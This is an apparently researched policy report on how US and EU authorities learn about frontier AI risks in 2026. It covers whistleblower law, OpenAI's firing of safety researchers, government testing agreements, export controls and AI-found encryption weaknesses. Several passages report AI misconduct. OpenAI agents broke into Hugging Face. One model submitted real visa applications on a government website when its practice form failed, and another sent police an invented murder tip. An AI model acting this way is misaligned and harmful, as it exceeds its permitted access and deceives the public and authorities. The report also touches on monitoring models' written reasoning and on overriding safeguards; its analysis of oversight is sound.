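Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, or security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology. The last category would let an employee report poorly protected model weights before anyone stole them.

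An employee could take the information to Congress, the Justice Department or a superior, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

| | California | EU | Federal bill |
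|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Employees | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers | Current and former employees; contractors |
| **Dangers that break no law** | Catastrophic risks only, and only for covered employees | Generally not protected | Protected if the company fails to respond properly to a specific danger |
| **Where to report** | Attorney general, federal authority or superior; other state agencies for violations of law | AI Office or national authorities | Congress, Justice Department or superior |
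| **In force** | Since January 2026 | Since August 2026 for AI Act infringements | No |

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. All three worked on safety and had argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor what a model intends to do. The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the events in an article that Hindustan Times also published, as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

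That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, proposed that companies avoid such designs. In August, Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

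Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR had brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak, and Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

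#### The two accounts

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that they had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

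The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups.

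Wang heard a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

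Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing secrets, and disappearing messages prevented it from checking what its staff had told an outsider. Korbak replies that using such messages is a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so other employees cannot learn from the case what to avoid.

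#### Protected report or breach of confidence?

Under SB 53, an employee's legal protection depends heavily on who receives the information. If Korbak, as a covered employee, had reported a catastrophic danger to the attorney general with reasonable cause, OpenAI could not lawfully have used a confidentiality policy to punish him. He would not have had that protection if he had told METR or Greenblatt the same thing, although they were probably better able to judge it. A company decides what its employees may tell its evaluators, and can treat any further disclosure as a breach of confidence.

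Balesni's conversations inside OpenAI may have a better claim to protection, because a senior executive could count as a superior. But he would have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger, and a court might find a warning about less readable models too general. If he met that standard and showed that the warning had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence of an independent reason for dismissing him. A well-documented breach of policy could be enough.

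The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, which quotes this request, calls clear rules "a key early test" for the company. Anthropic has such a rule for METR, and it excludes model architectures. A rule like this would make an employee's position clearer, but it would keep employees from discussing much of what worried Balesni, since a model's design affects how much of its reasoning people can read.

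The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for firing them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI says it is still committed to bringing in outside assessors.

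### Why useful reports may be rare

Employees of AI companies can have a lot of money at stake. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024).

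SB 53 prohibits contracts that prevent protected disclosures, but it does not stop a company from asking departing staff not to criticise it in public. Even without such a request, employees who own shares lose money if their report damages the company.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company attributed her dismissal to unrelated misconduct, which she denies. California's burden of proof would help in such a case only after she had shown that her objection was a protected report and contributed to the dismissal.

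Often only a few people see the important evidence. OpenAI's security team found the Medicare breach in an internal review, so most other employees probably could not have known about it. Companies restrict access to sensitive records for good reasons, but this leaves fewer potential whistleblowers and makes each one easier to identify. Employees who work with classified information also have to consider secrecy laws.

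A regulator must understand a tip to act on it. An official who does not know how developers monitor their models may not see why a less readable design matters. LawAI argues that both Cal OES and the attorney general need specialist expertise, and notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law. The AI Office has more technical staff and can formally demand a log mentioned in a tip.

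Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that employees had seen few dangers or that few employees were willing to report them.

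## How does the US government get information that no law requires?

No federal statute requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, and Congress has not passed the whistleblower bill. A federal official who wants to know how a frontier model behaves therefore usually has to ask its developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the Hugging Face breach as evidence that the country needs better rules for sharing such information. The *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) concludes from the same breach that the government had only "a limited view" of what frontier models can do.

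The US government gets information that no law requires through voluntary testing agreements, an executive order that invites companies to share models early, and pressure on companies that officials think have done too little.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, has agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

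Under these agreements, government staff can test a model before and after its release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where a company's own staff may lack the clearance to know whether a model's answer is correct. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and comment on them through TRAINS, the interagency taskforce that CAISI convenes.

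The word "frequently" implies that developers sometimes keep the safeguards on, and CAISI has no power to make them remove them. The agreements also concern models more than the companies that build them. NIST's announcement covers evaluations, joint research and information-sharing, but it mentions no duty to hand over training records, logs of internal use or reports of incidents. A tester who has a model for a few weeks can measure how well it hacks, but won't learn from it that someone decided to ignore an alert in the developer's network last month. OpenAI had had an agreement for almost two years when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

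The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three more companies have signed since, but Meta has not.

### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies, including the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST, 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models before release. The framework has four steps:

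1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, using a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model is above the threshold.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
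4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

A draft of Trump's AI executive order set the access period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final version expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or pre-clearance. The agencies have since finished the framework but may keep it confidential, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*.

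The framework depends on companies asking whether their models are covered. If a company never asks, the NSA may have nothing to measure until the model is on sale. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. And the access period leads up to a planned release. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a company could have followed the framework fully and still kept such a model to itself.

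The Congressional Research Service adds that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also says the government could learn more than the order provides for, because it may ask participating companies probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own attempts to make it misbehave. The drawback is that federal systems would then hold a collection of sensitive details that hackers would want.

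#### The NSA as examiner and user

The NSA is a natural choice to judge a model's hacking skills, since few organisations know more about hacking. But its director sets the threshold and also decides which models are above it. Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. An extra assessor would use up some of the 30 days, though, and Liu accepts that her proposal would take time and resources.

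Developers may not learn much from giving the government their models. They will see its assessments only "as appropriate", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that they have little ability to challenge a decision based on classified evidence. A company that learns nothing useful has less reason to share its best model again.

The government also wants these models for its own use. Three days after the executive order, Trump issued a national security memorandum telling the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the government's aim as "unfettered access", including for warfare.

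Safety testers need a version of a model without safeguards to find out how dangerous the model is, but a military user may want the same version because it follows any instruction. A company that objects to some military uses could therefore hesitate to give an unrestricted model to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, even though the executive order allows conditions on how agencies use the models they receive for testing.

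### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic was in this position. It was already in court with the Defense Department, which wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected that these purposes would include fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. The government had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards for public use. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had shown the government the model in advance and worked with officials to reduce its risks. On 12 June, within days of the release, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order the company to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models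 for everyone.

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of challenging the order in court. On 26 June, the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to HSF Kramer, the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government.

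#### Two explanations

Officials acted after reports that users could override Fable's safeguards and use the model to create cyber threats. Those reports explain the order's timing and why officials lifted the controls once Anthropic had worked on their concerns, even though the dispute over military use was still unresolved. They explain the order's form less well, because a ban on foreign nationals would have left an American criminal free to exploit the same weakness.

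The other explanation is that the government was punishing a company that had refused it unrestricted access, or trying to change the company's mind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also just published an open letter calling for more regulation of powerful models while the administration was resisting such regulation. This explanation would account for the 90-minute deadline and for such harsh treatment of a company that had cooperated. But it rests on the order of events, and HSF Kramer discusses the controls alongside the dispute but doesn't claim that the dispute caused them. The reported safeguard failures seem to me the better-documented cause, though the dispute may well have made officials less patient.

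#### What other developers could learn from it

HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for companies to stay out of the executive order's framework, even if it is voluntary. The firm also concludes that a company subject to such controls may do better to negotiate than to sue, since Anthropic had its models back in 18 days while its lawsuit over the supply-chain designation continued.

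Both lessons favour cooperation, but a developer deciding whether to show officials an unreleased model needs to know whether sharing makes a shutdown less likely. Anthropic shared its model and still lost access to its market. The government might have acted sooner or more harshly if the company had not shared it, but a competitor could equally conclude that showing officials a model early gives them more time to find reasons to intervene.

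Pressure did have some effect on OpenAI. In late June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations. The press reported this request two days before the alert of 27 June, after which OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue. Officials negotiating over a release will hear about the model's capabilities and customers, but they have no particular reason to ask about the previous night's alerts.

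### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's "four layers of controls and audits". Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to ensure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator assesses it again. A board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure someone fixes any problems.

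None of the four layers sends information to the government, and the reports go no further than the board. The reports could still help a regulator later, because an agency with the power to demand documents would know which ones to ask for.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

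### The visa forms and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

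Its first case arrived within a week. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the forms to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, citing The New York Times, dates them all to between May and August 2026. If the earlier date is right, most of the forms went unnoticed for more than a year.

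Anthropic found most of these cases by extending a search of its transcripts that it began in July. The search first covered hacking tests, then ordinary tasks in which a model was supposed to have internet access. In one case, a model that could not use a practice version of a government form found the real website and submitted the form there. In another, a model invented a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent it through a website for witnesses, but a spam filter caught it. According to the police, Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told them nine days later.

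The task force's leaders responded on 9 October with a statement, reproduced in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, repair any damage and prevent a repeat. They described this "notification and remediation process" as "not optional".

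#### Does the demand have legal force?

The demand has no legal force of its own because a task force without statutory authority cannot create a duty by issuing a statement. The officials did not define an incident, set a deadline beyond "immediately" or name a penalty. They told companies to honour their "obligations" and referred to the agreement that Trump had secured with the labs, but none of the agreement's four layers requires companies to notify the government.

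The task force's later conduct also suggests that its members knew the duty did not yet exist. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter proposes examining whether the law should require labs to notify the government of security breaches. On 17 October, eight days after the statement, Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

Companies could still face legal action under older laws. A company that publicly promised to monitor its models and didn't might face a deception case from the FTC. Executive Order 14409 directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, though prosecutors would struggle to prove criminal intent when an agent has escaped by accident. The task force plans a committee to coordinate the FTC, the Justice Department and other agencies, which might make such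 cases more likely. None of these measures requires a company to report an incident.

#### Designing a reporting process

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build the system through which labs report to the government. The system should provide "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. This range is much wider than California's definition of a critical safety incident, since a jailbreak need not hurt anyone. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

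Michael told the task force on 12 November that he was making progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The members also discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. This would protect operators attacked by an escaped agent, but not the developer that let it escape.

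His design could matter to the states as well, because California can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if it is at least as strict. Until the process exists, developers face a set of separate requests:

| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Models to test before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | Any stated duty to report incidents or share logs |
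| Framework under Executive Order 14409 (NSA, CISA, NIST and others) | Up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Other dangers; models that a company never plans to release |
| Cybersecurity clearinghouse under the same order (Treasury, NSA, CISA) | Help with finding and fixing software vulnerabilities | How the models themselves behave |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside evaluator and reports to the board | Reports to the government |
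| Task force's statement of 9 October | Immediate disclosure of incidents, and repair of any harm | A definition, a deadline and a penalty |

### What a company risks by telling the government

Informal arrangements have a clear advantage over the state laws because they can cover less serious incidents. Nobody was injured in the visa forms case, and it fell far below California's threshold, yet the federal government heard about it and answered within a day. Officials can also change what they ask for without waiting for a legislature, so if a new kind of failure appears next month, Michael can add it to his list.

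Anthropic came forward before the task force made its demand, so the demand can't explain the disclosure. The government also can't tell how many similar cases other companies have kept to themselves. Kupor seems aware of the problem. He said that the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. But to verify compliance, officials need a right to see the evidence, and the task force has no such right. Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models, but both can demand records under laws that Congress passed.

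The government's strongest power is to take a leading model away from its users, but officials can hardly do that every time a company reports an incident two weeks late, and developers know it. Developers cannot predict, however, when officials will use that power. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI policy could leave it "disproportionately or selectively targeted", with licensing restrictions among the possible consequences, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is not evidence that the government plans to target Anthropic, but it does show that the company's lawyers considered the risk worth mentioning.

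The earlier example, in which reporting an incident costs a company $50 million, shows how this uncertainty affects reporting. With no penalty for hiding the incident, the company will stay silent unless discovery is certain. Now suppose the company believes that if officials discover a cover-up, there is a 10% chance that they will shut down its main model, at a cost of $500 million. That adds an expected $50 million to the cost of being caught, as a $50 million fine would, so the company will report if the chance of discovery exceeds 50%.

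But the company may also fear a shutdown if it reports. If it puts that chance at 5%, reporting has an expected cost of $75 million, and the company will come forward only if the chance of discovery exceeds 75%. A government that relies on pressure would therefore get more reports if companies could count on better treatment for reporting than for hiding. Anthropic's experience in June gave them little reason to expect that, and a new administration could drop any assurance this one offers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a related complaint to CNN, saying that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

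## Can anyone outside the security agencies learn what they know?

AI developers share some of their most sensitive findings with US security agencies, which pass on very little. On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use, but did not say which encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Regulators such as Cal OES and the European Commission can ask a developer what it knows, but they have no power to ask the NSA.

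### What the agencies hold

The agencies have test results for models that the public has never seen. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 classifies both the hacking benchmark and the threshold above which the order covers a model. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but does not name the models. If he is right, a state official could read a company's published safety framework without knowing that the federal government has held back the company's next model.

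CAISI, the civilian testing unit, may also have become less open. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models.

The NSA also knows of weaknesses in software and cryptography, which it finds itself or learns about from companies. It collects intelligence on foreign developers too. VandeHei says some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the American companies' work on encryption. A regulator deciding how strictly companies must guard their models would want to know how likely such a theft is, but most of the evidence is secret.

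Finally, the agencies have records of their own use of AI. The Defense Department, for example, uses computer vision to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threats. When an agency runs a commercial model on a classified network, even the developer may not learn how it behaves there, because the logs stay with the government. Congress has required the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for publicly available models that they host in classified settings, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. The law's summary mentions no duty to publish the results.

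### How the information stays inside

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the basic US rules on classification. Officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret according to how much damage its release could do to national security. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their official work requires that particular information. A top-secret clearance alone therefore doesn't give a California official the right to read the NSA's test results.

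The agency that produced the information can also control where it goes next, because under originator control a recipient must ask that agency before passing it on. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave an example in December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC learned of the encryption weaknesses from its American partner through classified channels. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said those questions were "for NSA".

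Obama's order allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The NSA can classify its own analysis of a company's discovery, but the order gives it no general power over research that a company did with its own money. Much of the secrecy around AI findings therefore depends on companies agreeing to it, through contracts or informal understandings.

#### National security exemptions

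Disclosure laws usually make exceptions for security agencies. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records, and a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its activities.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act has a similar effect. It preserves member states' powers over national security whatever type of organisation does the work, so the exemption can extend to private contractors. It also excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A version of a chatbot that a company supplies only to a defence ministry can therefore be exempt, but a chatbot with other customers is not exempt just because the ministry also uses it.

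The exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. A provider that sells a model to the public therefore keeps its duties for that model even if an army also uses it. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model that a company trains only for an intelligence agency. The AI Office would also struggle to get facts from the agency itself, because the EU's treaties let a member state withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests.

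### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) that government secrecy and opaque AI make each other worse. In her Just Security essay of the same name, she explains that national security decisions take place inside one black box, because officials classify them, courts mostly defer to the president, and congressional committees have few staff and limited expertise. Many AI systems are a second black box, since even their programmers often cannot explain a particular output. Someone who gets past the secrecy may find that the officials do not understand the decision either.

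Deeks asks whether a secret activity is lawful, whether it works, who is responsible for mistakes and whether officials can justify it. AI makes each question harder. Suppose an intelligence agency puts someone under surveillance because a model flagged them. A government lawyer would need to know what data the model was trained on, which is hard to trace when a contractor trained it. An inspector would need to decide whether to blame the analyst, the contractor or the model. Congress might never learn that the agency had used AI, so it would not know that the case deserved attention. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks also warns that fast, automated cyber tools could clash and escalate into a war almost by accident.

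Her main remedy is a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the one that governs covert action. It would restrict some uses, ban AI in nuclear command and control, and require reports to Congress. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, a review process inside the executive branch, and an independent oversight board. Foreign allies and technology companies could also act as checks, because they see some of the agencies' work and the agencies need their cooperation.

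Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, welcomes much of this but doubts that the reporting models suit AI. A president can report a covert operation or a troop deployment as a single event, but an AI system may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions, so Congress would have to specify which ones it wanted to hear about. Patel, who works on civil liberties at the Brennan Center, also doubts that companies will restrain the agencies, because they keenly promote AI for national security and warn against regulation.

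Deeks wrote mainly about the agencies' own use of AI. A test score or a broken cipher involves only her first black box, secrecy, because anyone with access and the right training can understand it. In principle, that makes it easier to share with a regulator than an explanation of why a model chose a target.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

Most online security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on this kind of mathematics. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

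On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement published by the NSA that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They named no companies or algorithms and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to sensitive information, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers.

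The two messages are compatible. An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, so a weakness that nobody can yet exploit still endangers information that must stay secret for years. But readers had no way to judge how large the danger was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

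| Who | When | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and CAISI | From summer 2026 | The companies' progress towards breaking some encryption |
| Britain's NCSC | By 3 December, through classified channels | Enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid, and affected algorithms in use |
| The public | 2 December | That AI companies had found weaknesses, and that the threat was not immediate and widespread |
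| The public | 5 December | That Anthropic and OpenAI had found them separately, and that the flaws are in the mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards |

The companies' statement mentions reporting only to the US government. None of the AI reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU clearly required them to tell anyone else. A model's discovery of a weakness during a test does not fit the laws' definitions of an incident, because the model has not escaped, deceived its developer or hurt anybody.

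NIST (2026), which sets civilian cryptography standards, posted its own statement on 3 December. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, the statement reaffirmed NIST's confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring older ones, but gave no dates.

#### The request to pause

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times story cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. In their joint statement, the companies defend continued testing and argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Outsiders know of the request only through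 the press, so they cannot tell how much research it covered or what would happen to a company that refused.

#### The case for and against withholding the details

A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics requires everyone to replace the algorithm. Britain's timetable for replacement gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Publishing the method of exploiting the weakness now would help attackers long before most organisations had finished replacing the algorithm, and even naming the algorithm would show a rival laboratory where to look. The agencies and companies can also argue that defenders already know what to do, because the remedy is the same whichever older algorithm is weak.

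In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian writes that the people who know the details have, as he understands it, promised secrecy and risk losing access to the research if they speak. Everyone else has to work from partial information, so a hospital that can afford to replace only some of its systems this year does not know which to replace first. The public also has to trust the NSA, which could benefit if other countries keep using a weak algorithm. Soghoian notes that many cryptographers distrust the agency, although he calls it the most useful source of technical information in this episode.

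Secrecy is also hard to maintain when insiders have to act on what they know. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information". According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common encryption method. The announcements do not prove that P-256 is one of the weak algorithms, but a foreign intelligence service can draw inferences from them at least as well as a hospital can.

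Anthropic handled a different set of findings more openly. In November it privately showed several outside cryptographers its research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes how an expert group found no practical break and published its assessment alongside the research. Rumours had already spread by then, so openness did not prevent a scare, but it gave outsiders a proof they could check. Anthropic's choice was easier in that case because publication gave attackers nothing they could use.

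Such a discovery has been kept secret before. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing a US encryption standard discovered a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990. The secrecy protected an American advantage for more than 15 years, but in the meantime other designers produced ciphers that the technique could break. AI probably shortens the time such secrets last. Two companies have already found the new weaknesses independently, and a third group might do the same without telling anyone.

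### How the government decides whether to reveal a flaw

The US has a formal procedure for flaws that its agencies discover and nobody else seems to know about. It is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its current charter in 2017. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The NSA may want to use it to spy, while the Commerce Department may want the manufacturer to fix it. The process works as follows:

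1. An agency submits the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to respond.
3. Agencies that disagree try to reach a consensus. If they fail, a board with members from about ten departments and agencies votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the manufacturer, within seven business days where possible.
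5. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The board weighs how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or police work. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the White House.

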